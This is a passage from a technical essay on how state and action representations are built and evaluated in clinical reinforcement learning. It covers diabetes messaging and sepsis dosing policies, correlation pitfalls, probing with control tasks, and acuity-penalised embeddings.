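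4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

Each repetition reduces the total squared distance between the messages and their centres. A new message joins the cluster with the nearest centre. If the bedtime message lies at distances of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1 from the four centres, it belongs to cluster 2, and the policy's recommendation to an educator would be "send a message from cluster 2".

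Two messages may be close together because both recommend more insulin, because both are long, or because the same clinician wrote them. K-means groups messages by distance alone, so it doesn't separate the similarities that matter for glucose from those that don't. Ferstad and colleagues used four clusters to match the number of clinical types, and also tried two and three.

A clinician could read the messages nearest each cluster's centre and try to name the cluster. Ferstad and colleagues do not report trying this, so some clusters may have had a clinical meaning that nobody looked for.

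### When two messages can share a label

Estimating the effect of a type of message requires an assumption that Ferstad and colleagues call conditional consistency. Write φ(m) for the type of message m, g(x) for the state representation of a patient with raw data x, and R(x, m) for the reward if that patient receives that message. Then for every state s, and any two messages with φ(m) = φ(m′),

E[R(x, m) | g(x) = s] = E[R(x, m′) | g(x) = s]

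Messages of the same type must have the same average effect among patients whom the policy cannot distinguish.

Dose size can easily break this assumption. Suppose that for girls in our patient's state, raising the dinner dose by 5% adds 2 points of TIR and raising it by 20% adds 6. Both messages have the type "highs only". If clinicians sent three small increases for every large one, the estimated effect of the type would be 3 points. If they sent three large increases for every small one, it would be 5. Neither number is the effect of either message, and the estimate would change if clinicians started choosing small increases more often.

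Taken literally, the assumption probably fails even for doses of the same size. "Highs only" includes advice to take more insulin at breakfast and advice to take more at dinner. The breakfast advice would not help the girl's evening glucose and might make her glucose too low in the morning. Educators avoid this by looking at the chart before they write, so it makes more sense to read the action as an instruction to the educator to write to this patient about highs. The estimate then describes what happens when this clinic's educators write such messages. It can still help to rank patients, but it wouldn't apply to a program that wrote the messages itself.

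Finer message types would make the assumption more plausible, but their effects would be harder to learn. Eleven yes-or-no features allow 2,048 combinations, and the 91 training patients received only about 3,700 messages. The ignored features could still be used to check the assumption. For example, one could estimate the effect of "highs only" messages separately for those with and without a dose change. A large difference would show that the type combines treatments with different effects. Ferstad and colleagues report no such comparison.

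### How the clinical types were chosen and labelled

Ferstad and colleagues began defining the four types by estimating the treatment effect associated with each feature, to make sure they included features with much larger effects than simply receiving any message. Then they grouped the features by clinical meaning. K-means formed the clusters from the text alone, without these effect estimates. If policies built on the clinical types bring more benefit than policies built on the clusters, some of the advantage may come from the effect screening rather than from clinical knowledge.

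The screening does not necessarily inflate the final estimate of benefit. Ferstad and colleagues built their representations on the training patients, and if they also screened on those patients, the screening did not use the test patients. But the comparison between types and clusters is still unequal. A fairer comparison might start with 20 clusters, estimate their effects in the training patients and merge them into four. Alternatively, clinicians could define the types without seeing any outcomes.

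Gemini's labels are a separate concern. Gemini labelled the note in the last column of the table as recommending a change to the long-acting insulin dose at night, but the note contains no recommendation. It gives only the patient's average glucose, 390, and the share of time spent in a target range of 70–150, 1%. Its third-person wording also reads more like a remark to a colleague than advice to a patient.

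Those three errors don't affect the note's type, because the rules ignore the features involved. The label for targeting high glucose does affect it. In the prompt, this feature describes what a recommendation is aimed at, and the note has no recommendation, so the label is wrong. It moves the note from "other" to "highs only", the same type as the bedtime message. Mistakes like this make the types more alike and the differences between their estimated effects harder to see.

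One example can't establish an error rate, and the researchers may have shortened the note for publication. However, they report no check of the labels against human readers. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim, 2026) describes wide variation in how well language models classify social science texts, and studies how prompt wording affects accuracy. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than the 2024 version of Gemini Pro. A clinic could check the model's labels by having two educators label a few hundred random messages, then comparing their labels with each other's and with the model's. Until someone does this, it is uncertain how well the names of the types describe their messages.

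### Dose grids in sepsis

Sepsis treatments are easier to describe because the records already give doses as numbers, but researchers still have to decide which doses count as the same action. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained the best-known design, the AI Clinician, on records from 17,083 admissions to intensive care (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, 2018). It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), an earlier study with a similar grid of fluid and vasopressor doses, focuses on these treatments because both are very important in sepsis but doctors disagree about when to give them and how much to give.

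The AI Clinician divides a patient's stay into four-hour blocks. For each block, Komorowski and colleagues recorded the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose. They gave each treatment five levels, one for a zero dose and four that each contain a quarter of the non-zero doses. Combining the levels gives 5 × 5 = 25 actions. When the policy picks an action, it shows the median dose within the chosen level of each treatment.

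A doctor can read "180–530 mL of fluid" without any training in machine learning, but the grid leaves out much of what a doctor decides. It combines salt solutions, other fluids and blood products, adjusted for their concentration, into one volume. It also converts five vasopressors into equivalent doses of norepinephrine. In a later experiment with clinicians, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes the vasopressor suggestion as a dose of noradrenaline, another name for norepinephrine, although the policy learned from all five drugs. The grid records only the highest vasopressor dose, so ten minutes at that dose looks the same as four hours.

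The policy is also limited to treatments that clinicians gave reasonably often to patients in the same state. This is a sensible precaution, but a doctor who sees the recommended dose can't tell whether the alternatives were rated worse or had been excluded.

Dividing the doses into quarters balances the data, but the boundaries need not match the way doctors give fluids. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, redrew the fluid levels on the advice of a critical care physician:

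| Fluid level | AI Clinician, per four hours | Tang, Modi and colleagues, per four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 1–50 mL | Under 500 mL |
| 3 | 50–180 mL | 500 mL to 1 L |
| 4 | 180–530 mL | 1–2 L |
| 5 | Over 530 mL | Over 2 L |

The AI Clinician's top fluid level groups 600 mL with 3 L, while three of its levels divide up volumes almost all below 500 mL. Both versions have 25 actions with readable names, but only the second has fluid boundaries chosen for clinical relevance. Recent work uses both approaches and others. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) takes its 25 actions from the distribution of doses, and *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives a language model a 5 × 5 grid. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies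 in sepsis* (2021) uses six vasopressor levels, which makes 30 actions. "Level 4" may therefore mean different treatments in different studies.

The length of the time block matters too, because a litre given over one hour is a different treatment from a litre given over four. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) pairs the measurements from one block with the treatment in the next, so that the description of the patient comes before the treatment it is meant to guide.

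Tang, Modi and colleagues also had the policy offer the doctor a set of doses instead of one best dose. The set includes every dose whose expected result stays within a chosen margin of the best, even if the worst offered dose is chosen at every later step. With a margin of 5%, half of the states had more than one acceptable action. Often these were neighbouring fluid levels, so the doctor could choose between them based on factors the reward leaves out, such as side effects. In some states, however, the set contained both very high doses of the two treatments and no treatment at all. The researchers suggest that these patients were so ill that the outcome would be similar either way. The data may instead have been too sparse to distinguish the options, and the set alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

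### Adding up the effects of separate drugs

A grid of possible treatments grows quickly when a treatment has more parts. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) starts with levels that clinicians defined for six ventilator settings, which produce 26,880 combinations. It keeps only the 1,870 (about 7%) that occur in the data, arguing that clinicians avoid the others because they are unsafe, though some may just be rare. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) lists 576 drug combinations from only 40 patients.

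Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, avoid learning about every combination separately. Their method gives each drug its own score and adds the scores together:

Q(s, fluid, vasopressor) = q₁(s, fluid) + q₂(s, vasopressor)

Q is again the expected discounted sum of rewards. For each state, the full grid has 25 values to learn. The factored version has five fluid scores and five vasopressor scores, but only nine values to learn, because raising all the fluid scores and lowering all the vasopressor scores by the same amount leaves their sums unchanged. With factoring, every patient who received 1–2 L of fluid helps to estimate the value of that volume, whatever their vasopressor dose.

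The formula assumes that the benefit of one drug doesn't depend on the dose of the other. Suppose fluids alone and a vasopressor alone are each worth 1 point, and the data contain all four combinations equally often. The table gives the true values and the formula's closest fit, first when the drugs reinforce each other and then when they interfere.

| Treatment | Reinforcing, true | Reinforcing, fitted | Interfering, true | Interfering, fitted |
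|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Fluids only | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Vasopressor only | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Both | 3 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

When the drugs reinforce each other, every fitted value is wrong, but the policy still correctly chooses both drugs. When the drugs interfere with each other, the policy still chooses both, although either drug alone would be twice as good. Tang, Makar and colleagues argue that sepsis treatment is closer to the reinforcing case, because fluids and vasopressors raise blood pressure by different mechanisms. They suggest adding an interaction term or returning to the full list of combinations for drugs known to interact.

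They tested the method on a sepsis simulator with three treatments that could each be on or off. With fewer than 5,000 simulated patients and randomly chosen treatments, the factored policies did better than the unfactored ones. With more data, the unfactored policies eventually overtook them, because extra data reduce random error but not the error from a wrong formula.

On real records of 19,287 patients, the unfactored policy almost never recommended more than 500 mL of fluid in four hours. Clinicians and the factored policy both chose such volumes more often. Tang, Makar and colleagues suggest that the patients who received large volumes were too few and too varied for the unfactored method to learn from. A doctor reading the unfactored policy's advice could easily have mistaken this shortage of data for evidence against large volumes.

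Factoring also makes the values easier to read, since a doctor can look at separate scores for fluids and vasopressors. But the scores would look just as simple if the drugs interacted strongly, because the formula cannot represent interactions. The policy's states were learned embeddings, so a doctor could read the actions but not the description of the patient they were based on.

### Actions that match clinical decisions

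Some recent studies base their actions on the decisions clinicians face. *Insulin4RL* (2026), a dataset on insulin infusions in intensive care, shows that clinicians tend to change doses in distinct steps. Its policies therefore choose whether to do nothing, stop the infusion or change the rate, with 16 possible actions. A grid of total doses would hide the difference between leaving an infusion alone and deliberately setting it to the same rate again.

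The 2025 OVISS study, described in *ABC's of AI*, narrows the choice further. Its model was built to find the best time to start one drug, vasopressin, after septic shock begins. A doctor can easily understand a recommendation to start now or wait, but it covers only a small part of treatment.

*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead lets policies set oxygen, vasopressors and fluids on continuous scales. This removes the arbitrary boundaries between doses, although an exact dose may suggest more precision than the data support. The benchmark's reward also shows why the treatment and the patient should be described separately. The reward is based on SOFA, an organ failure score that rates patients as sicker when they receive a higher vasopressor dose. A policy can therefore improve its reward by giving less of the drug, even if the patient's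 condition hasn't changed.

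## Measuring the correlation between states and actions

When a patient's glucose runs low, an educator who writes to her will probably write about the lows. So if the state records low glucose, and the action types separate messages about lows from other messages, the two should be correlated in the clinic's records. Ferstad and colleagues test for this correlation, which they expect "if the representations capture how clinicians make decisions". They conclude that the clinician-informed representations pass the test and the learned ones do not.

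### The reported correlations

Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. A message is not a quantity, but one can code each type as 1 on days when an educator sent it and 0 on all other days. Harshvardhan and Ranjan (2026), in *smartcor*, prove that Pearson's formula then reduces to

r = (m₁ − m₀)/s × √(p(1 − p))

Here m₁ is the average of the state variable on days with the message, m₀ is the average on days without it, s is the variable's standard deviation over all days, and p is the share of days with the message.

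Suppose patients have spent 5% of their time below 70 mg/dL on days when educators send a message about lows and 2% on other days, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If educators send these messages on 10% of days, r is 1 × 0.30 = 0.30. If they send them on 1% of days, r is only 0.10, although the difference in glucose is the same.

Ferstad and colleagues report 32 correlations. Half pair clinical features with the clinical message types:

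| Share of time | Highs and lows | Highs only | Lows only | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low (below 54) | 0.021 | −0.032 | 0.072 | 0.006 |
| Low (below 70) | 0.019 | −0.042 | **0.096** | 0.011 |
| High (above 180) | 0.020 | 0.044 | −0.066 | 0.004 |
| Very high (above 250) | −0.004 | 0.010 | −0.050 | −0.021 |

The other half pair four coordinates of the TS2Vec embedding with the four clusters of message text:

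| TS2Vec coordinate | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.013 | −0.006 | 0.004 | **−0.023** |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| 3 | −0.005 | 0.004 | 0.000 | −0.006 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.014 |

The correlations for the clinical states mostly follow the expected pattern. Lows-only messages are associated with more low glucose and less high glucose, and highs-only messages show the reverse, though more weakly. The largest clinical correlation is 0.096, about four times the largest TS2Vec correlation, which has an absolute value of 0.023.

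Very high glucose fits the pattern badly. Its correlation with highs-only messages is 0.010, and its correlation with "other" messages, which make up most of the total, is negative. Patients with more very high glucose must therefore have received slightly fewer messages overall. This may be because the calculation pools all patients. Suppose one patient usually has very high glucose and hears from the clinic once a month, while another rarely does and hears from it every week. Even if each hears from it more often in her own worst weeks, the pooled correlation can be negative. Subtracting each patient's average from the state variable before computing r would show whether educators respond to a bad week.

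### How large a correlation of 0.096 is

Squaring r gives the share of variance that a straight line accounts for, which is 0.9% when r is 0.096. The rarity of the messages keeps r small, as in the example above, so one needs to know how rare they are to judge whether the relationship is negligible.

About 10,700 messages over 199,000 patient-days is equivalent to a message on 5.4% of days. At most 15% of the labelled messages treat lows, so lows-only messages would occur on no more than 0.8% of days. With the higher count of 25,000 labelled messages, that limit would be 1.9%. A reasonable working estimate is 1%.

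McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, give a formula that converts r into the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations within the groups:

d = r / √((1 − r²) p(1 − p))

The table applies it to the largest value from each half of the results and gives the highest possible r at each rate for a normally distributed variable.

| Share of days with the message | Highest possible r | Difference implied by 0.096 | Difference implied by 0.023 |
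|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 2% | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.23 |

At a message rate of 1%, patients whose educators sent them a lows-only message had spent almost one standard deviation more time low than the others. By the usual convention, a difference above 0.8 standard deviations is large. Each extra standard deviation of time low goes with an increase of about one percentage point in the daily chance of such a message, which roughly doubles it. The chance is still small, so a patient's time low alone isn't enough to expect a message on any given day.

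*Maximal point-polyserial correlation for non-normal random distributions* (Barbiero, 2024) gives the highest possible r as φ(z)/√(p(1 − p)), where z is the cut-off that a share p of days exceeds and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The correlation reaches this maximum when educators send the message on exactly the days with the highest values of the variable. *Maximal correlation between normal and dichotomous variables* (1986) argues that researchers should judge a correlation against this maximum instead of against 1. The correlation of 0.096 is about a third of the maximum.

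This adjustment is only rough for low glucose, because most patients spend little time low and a few spend a lot. For an exponential variable, which has a similar shape, the correlation at a 1% rate can range only from about −0.10 to a ceiling of about 0.46. Negative correlations with time low, such as the −0.042 for highs-only messages, are therefore limited to a much smaller range than positive ones. A good educator should not get close to the ceiling either, since that would mean choosing whom to write to by a single number.

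Babchishin and Helmus (2015), in *The influence of base rates on correlations*, found the same problem in practice. They compared 109 yes-or-no items from risk assessments of 60,415 Canadian offenders with the parole officer's overall rating of risk. One item, a past offence against a disabled or infirm victim, applied to 0.6% of people. Its correlation with the rating was 0.06, which would usually count as trivial, but its AUROC was 0.72, which counts as large. Across all the items, the distance of an item's frequency from 50% accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the size of the correlations. Babchishin and Helmus recommend measures that depend less on frequency, such as AUROC or the standardised difference.

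Here, AUROC is the probability that a random day with a lows-only message has more time low than a random day without one. If the variable were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, the AUROC at a 1% rate would be about 75%. For the largest TS2Vec value, it would be 56%, where 50% is chance.

The last comparison assumes that cluster 4 is as rare as lows-only messages, but Ferstad and colleagues do not report how often any cluster occurs. McGrath and Meyer point out that correlations with two yes-or-no variables can rank differently from the underlying differences if one variable is much rarer. But rarity is unlikely to explain the gap. For 0.023 to represent a difference as large as 0.97, cluster 4 would have to contain only about 110 of the 10,700 messages, whereas an even split would give each cluster more than 2,600.

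### Which days belong in the calculation

Coordinate 2 of TS2Vec correlates positively with every cluster, so the calculation must include days without a message. Each message belongs to exactly one cluster. If the calculation covered only days with messages, the coordinate's mean in every cluster would have to be above its overall mean, which is impossible.

Including these days makes the correlations harder to interpret, because educators review patients only about once a week. On most of the other days nobody looked at the girl's chart, so the 0 in the data doesn't reflect a decision. Suppose an educator reviews every patient weekly and sends lows-only messages on 1% of all days. Days with those messages would then make up about 7% of review days. The same difference of 0.97 standard deviations would give a correlation of 0.24 on review days, compared with 0.096 across all days, even though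 the educator's practice is the same.

Including all days also mixes the decision to write with the choice of what to write about. One could separate them by testing first whether the state predicts that any message is sent on a review day, and then whether it predicts the type of message when one is sent. The second test matters more for judging the message types, because a representation could do well on the first by recognising patients in trouble without distinguishing highs from lows.

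### How certain the values are

Ferstad and colleagues report no confidence intervals for the correlations. When r is small, its standard error is about 1/√n, where n is the number of independent observations. If all 199,000 patient-days were independent, the standard error would be 0.0022 and the 95% margin of error about 0.004, so even the correlation of 0.023 would be about ten standard errors from zero.

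But the days are not independent, because they come from only 281 patients. If some patients tend to have more lows than others, and some tend to get more messages, a few unusual patients can shift the correlation. For groups of equal size, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (n̄ − 1) × ρₛ × ρₐ

where n̄ is the number of days per patient, ρₛ is the share of the variation in the state that lies between patients, and ρₐ is the same share for the action. The study has about 708 days per patient. Suppose half the variation in time low is between patients. Suppose also that patients' rates of lows-only messages vary around 1% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, which makes ρₐ about 0.01. The variance is then 4.5 times as large, and the margin rises from 0.004 to 0.009. Thirteen of the sixteen clinical values are larger than this, compared with six of the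 sixteen TS2Vec values.

Overlapping windows increase the uncertainty further, because states on neighbouring days share most of their readings. If an educator writes to the girl about lows twice in ten days, the two messages count as separate observations, although they respond to largely the same glucose readings. It is also unclear whether the correlations cover all the patients or only one of the three groups the study split them into. If they cover only one group, the margin of 0.009 becomes about 0.016.

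A more reliable way to get the margin is to resample whole patients:

1. Draw 281 patients at random from the 281, allowing repeats, and keep all the days of each patient drawn.
2. Recompute every correlation.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling whole patients keeps each patient's overlapping windows and repeated messages together, so it requires no assumptions about how strongly they are related. Ferstad and colleagues already use this method for their estimates of benefit. They could also use it for the gap between the clinical features and the embedding. In every resample, they would find the largest of the sixteen values for the clinical features and the largest of the sixteen for the embedding, then take the difference. Repeating the selection in each resample would account for having picked the largest values.

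### Why single coordinates put an embedding at a disadvantage

Time low is a single number that measures exactly what a message about lows is meant to address. An embedding may contain the same information spread across several coordinates.

Suppose an embedding has eight uncorrelated coordinates, and one of them has a correlation of 0.10 with a type of message. If we rotate the axes so that this signal spreads evenly over all eight, each new coordinate has a correlation of 0.10/√8 = 0.035. A table of single correlations would then make the embedding look only a third as informative, even though a model that can take weighted sums of the coordinates can undo the rotation and predict messages exactly as well as before.

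TS2Vec's training does little to align individual coordinates with clinical quantities. Its loss compares vectors by their dot products, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together. The later step that keeps each coordinate's highest value depends on the axes, but it doesn't favour axes that a clinician would recognise.

For uncorrelated coordinates, one can recover the joint correlation by adding the squares and taking the root. For cluster 4, this gives

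√(0.023² + 0.016² + 0.006² + 0.014²) = 0.032

The embedding has eight coordinates, and Ferstad and colleagues show four of them. If the other four held as much information as these, the joint value would be 0.045, and the clinical features' advantage would fall from a factor of about four to about two. Some advantage would probably remain, because the four clinical features together can also exceed the 0.096 that one of them achieves alone.

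Correlated coordinates could change the picture much more, and nothing in the method prevents TS2Vec's coordinates from being correlated. Take two coordinates whose correlations with a message are 0.02 and −0.02, and whose correlation with each other is 0.9. For two variables, the squared joint correlation is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂ρ)/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between them. This comes to 0.008, so the joint correlation is 0.09. The two coordinates nearly always move together, and the message goes with the small gap between them. A table of single correlations would show two negligible values where the pair is almost as informative as time low. The printed figures therefore can't establish how much the whole embedding reveals about what educators did.

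The choice of rows also favours the clinical side. Of the 48 features, the table includes the four most closely related to highs and lows, while the four TS2Vec coordinates have no such connection to the clusters. The comparison leaves out UMAP, the other learned embedding.

Pearson correlation can also miss nonlinear relationships, which is a problem for both kinds of representation. For example, an educator might write about highs and lows only when a patient has many of both, and send a different message when a patient has many of just one. Neither variable alone would then correlate strongly with the combined message, which may be one reason the correlations for "highs and lows" messages are around 0.02.

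### Fairer tests of association

The most direct alternative is to predict the action from the whole state. One would train a model on some of the patients to estimate the probability of each message type, then test it on the rest. The model can combine coordinates and learn nonlinear relationships, so it doesn't matter which axes an embedding uses. Scoring each message type by AUROC would keep rare types from looking unpredictable just because they are rare.

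Testing on new patients is necessary because extra coordinates always improve the fit to old data, even if they are pure noise. The full clinical list has 48 features, so its fit can improve this way much more than that of TS2Vec, which has eight. Matsson and colleagues used this kind of prediction to compare ways of representing a patient's history. Ferstad and colleagues had most of what they needed to do the same, because their estimates of benefit rely on models that predict which message a clinician will send. The inputs to those models are the features that clinicians see on the dashboard, and the study does not report the models' accuracy. Refitting the models with each state representation would allow a proper comparison.

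Canonical correlation is a simpler option that stays closer to the original test. It searches for the weighted sum of state variables and the weighted sum of action indicators that correlate most strongly:

maximise corr(w₁s₁ + … + w₈s₈, v₁a₁ + … + v₄a₄)

Rotating the embedding changes the weights w but not the maximum correlation. The weights v combine the actions in the same way, so a distinction spread over several clusters can still count. The method does not detect curved relationships. The weights should be fitted on one group of patients and the score computed on another. Rare actions still limit the result, as they do for ordinary correlation.

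Either test should cover all the pairings of states and actions. Ferstad and colleagues report only two of the four, shown here by their largest values:

| | Clinical message types | Text clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical features | 0.096 | Not reported |
| TS2Vec | Not reported | 0.023 |

Both the states and the actions change between the 0.096 and 0.023 results, so either could have caused the drop. If TS2Vec predicted the clinical message types well, the embedding would have kept the relevant information about glucose, and the problem would be the clusters, which may group messages by length or style. If TS2Vec predicted neither kind of action well while the clinical features predicted both, the problem would be the embedding. Ferstad and colleagues write that the black-box representations "are not learning relationships that are relevant to clinicians' actions". The reported values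 are compatible with that, but also with a useful embedding paired with uninformative clusters.

### What a high correlation can reflect

Even a strong result on these tests could have several explanations besides clinical reasoning. One is the TIDE dashboard, which flags patients with too many lows and shows the educator their time low. An educator who followed the flag mechanically would produce a high correlation between time low and messages about lows.

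The results partly fit this explanation. Time low and time very low are both on the dashboard and have the strongest correlations with the matching messages. Time high is not on the dashboard, but an educator can work it out from TIR and time low. Its correlation with highs-only messages is weaker. Time very high is not on the dashboard and can't be worked out from it, and its correlation is close to zero. The pattern could also arise because educators treat lows as more urgent.

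The wording of the messages can also create a correlation. Both the bedtime message and the note that Gemini mislabelled quote the patient's average glucose. In such cases the state and the action label may agree because both contain the same reading. One could check this by removing the numbers from the messages, relabelling them and measuring how far the correlations fall.

Habit could also contribute to the correlation between states and actions. A patient who often has lows may get much the same message month after month, and an educator may favour certain advice. In the arthritis data, the previous treatment alone predicted most drug choices. To find out how much the current state adds, one could predict each message from the patient's previous messages, then include the current state and measure how much the predictions improve.

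A low correlation is just as ambiguous. Suppose a clinic decided by lottery which patients got a message and of what type. The data would be well suited to learning which messages work, because the patients who got each type would be comparable. But every correlation between states and actions would be close to zero, including those for time low and TIR, so clinician-informed features would fail the test even though a policy built on them could be as readable as any other.

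The calculation uses only the descriptions of patients and the messages that educators sent, not the learned policy. It therefore describes the clinicians' behaviour policy and can show whether a pair of representations preserves that pattern. Reversing the learned policy's ranking, so that the clinic wrote first to the patients with the least to gain, would leave all 32 correlations unchanged.

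## Testing whether an embedding holds clinical features and whether the policy uses them

Research on neural networks offers more direct tests than a table of correlations. Applied to the diabetes policies, they would go as follows:

1. Choose clinical features that should affect the decision, such as TIR, time below 70 mg/dL and average glucose after dinner.
2. Train a simple model, known as a probe, to predict each feature from the embedding, and score it on patients who were not in its training data.
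3. Train the same kind of probe on meaningless labels (a control task) to see how much it can learn by memorising.
4. Compare the probe's score with what a similar model achieves from the raw inputs.
5. Change the feature in the policy's input, hold everything else fixed, and count how often the recommendation changes.

Steps 2 to 4 test whether the embedding holds the feature, and step 5 tests whether the policy uses it. Clinician-informed representations need only step 5, because their inputs are the clinical features.

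### Probes and control tasks

The usual probe is linear, so for TS2Vec it would predict TIR as a weighted sum of the eight coordinates plus a constant. Rotating the embedding before fitting the probe wouldn't change its predictions. A more flexible probe, such as a neural network, can also find nonlinear relationships, but it may learn to compute TIR itself rather than read it from the embedding. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that has lost no information. Such a probe could learn to compute TIR from the 4,032 raw readings, but that wouldn't make the raw readings an interpretable description of the patient.

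Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure this. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the numbers that the language model ELMo computes for that word. In the control task, each distinct word has a random label that never changes, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

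| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes predict parts of speech with equal accuracy, but the large network memorises so well that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes them.

Giving each patient a random label is not a useful control task when all the test patients are new, because a probe can't have memorised labels for patients who weren't in its training data. Every probe scores at chance on the control, so selectivity adds nothing to the ordinary score. The control is more useful on new days from the training patients. If a probe can recover a child's random label from a day that wasn't in its training data, the embedding identifies individual children, and the probe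 could learn who uses a pump by recognising the child. Scoring the real task on new patients rules this out. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) keeps each patient's brain recordings in the same split whenever the data identify the patients.

A high score on a control task can come from the representation rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74% on random word labels, although the study's other results suggested that the method itself learned little. The study therefore questions the assumption that a representation lacks the information needed for a random task. An embedding that preserves each child's usual glucose pattern would make random labels easy for any probe to learn.

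### Comparing with the raw data

TIR is an exact function of the glucose readings, so if a probe can't recover it perfectly, the embedding has either lost some of the information or stored it in a form the probe can't use. But researchers often use probes on health records to predict outcomes, which can't be calculated exactly. *FoMoH* (2025), for example, fits logistic regressions to fixed embeddings to compare how useful different models are for prediction. A probe's score in such cases is hard to interpret unless it is compared with the score of a simple model trained on the raw data.

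Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) made that comparison in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*. They studied FlatASCEND, a model trained on coded health records, and predicted deaths from three descriptions of each patient: the model's own embedding, that embedding recoded by a sparse autoencoder, and a count of how often each code appeared in the record. A sparse autoencoder replaces an embedding with a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each has a recognisable meaning. The scores are AUROC percentages.

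| Data | Embedding | Recoded features | Code counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, eICU, first 48 hours | 88.0 | 87.1 | 82.7 |
| Intensive care, MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 91.4 | 83.6 | 86.4 |
| Outpatients, INSPECT, first year | 80.0 | 69.7 | 78.5 |

For the outpatients, the embedding's score of 80.0 is weak evidence that it holds information about risk, because counting codes gives 78.5. With only 41 deaths in that group, the 1.5-point gap could easily be chance. In two of the three datasets, the recoded features did worse than counting. When the records ran to the end of the intensive-care stay, the scores from the embedding and the recoded features rose to between 96.7 and 99.8, because events such as orders for comfort care reveal the outcome.

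### Acuity scores in seven sepsis embeddings

The medical study closest to this question is *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* by Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020). They used records of 19,418 patients with sepsis, with 33 measurements such as blood pressure and lactate, and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They compared seven encoders, which are programs that turn a patient's measurements into an embedding. Six build the embedding step by step from the patient's history, and a simpler one does not. They trained each one by predicting the patient's next measurements from the embedding and the treatment.

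Killian and colleagues then checked how the embeddings correlated with three acuity scores, SOFA, SAPS II and OASIS, which clinicians use to summarise how ill a patient is. They also trained a second version of each encoder with a penalty for low correlation:

Loss = L(Oₜ₊₁, Ôₜ₊₁) − [λ₁ρ_SOFA(Ŝₜ) + λ₂ρ_SAPS II(Ŝₜ) + λ₃ρ_OASIS(Ŝₜ)]

Here L is the error in predicting the next measurements Oₜ₊₁, Ŝₜ is the embedding, and each ρ is the embedding's Pearson correlation with one of the scores. The weights λ determine how much the correlations count, and the researchers set them equal. Training minimises the loss, so it pushes the correlations up. The table gives the range of average correlations across the seven encoders.

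| Acuity score | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty, with demographic facts as inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.65 |
| SAPS II | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.31 to 0.41 | 0.38 to 0.52 |
| OASIS | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.50 to 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.67 |

The penalty worked as designed but did not make the embeddings more useful. Predictions of the next measurements got slightly worse for five encoders and noticeably worse for the other two. Killian and colleagues also trained a treatment policy on each embedding and estimated its results from past records, but these estimates did not show that the penalty helped. The choice of encoder mattered much more. The neural CDE, an encoder based on differential equations, led to the policy with by far the best estimated results, while three other complex encoders did worse than the simple one.

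This makes sense because acuity scores are calculated from a patient's measurements, most of which the encoder already had. The penalty added little new information about the patient and mainly changed how the encoder arranged the information it had. A developer who wanted an embedding to look clinically sensible could therefore add such a penalty and report a correlation of 0.65 with SOFA without making the policy any better or easier to follow.

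The near-zero correlations in the first column are also weaker evidence than they look. Killian and colleagues conclude that these embeddings fail to encode information correlated with the scores. But the average is probably taken over signed correlations, so positive and negative values cancel. If one coordinate correlated with SOFA at 0.6 and another at −0.6, the average would be zero, although either coordinate alone would be informative. A linear probe for SOFA would show whether the embeddings encode the score. It might well succeed, since an embedding that predicts next measurements has to retain much of what goes into the score.

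The same reading of the average suggests why the penalty could hurt. If d coordinates have an average correlation of r with one score, their average correlation with each other must be at least

(d·r² − 1)/(d − 1)

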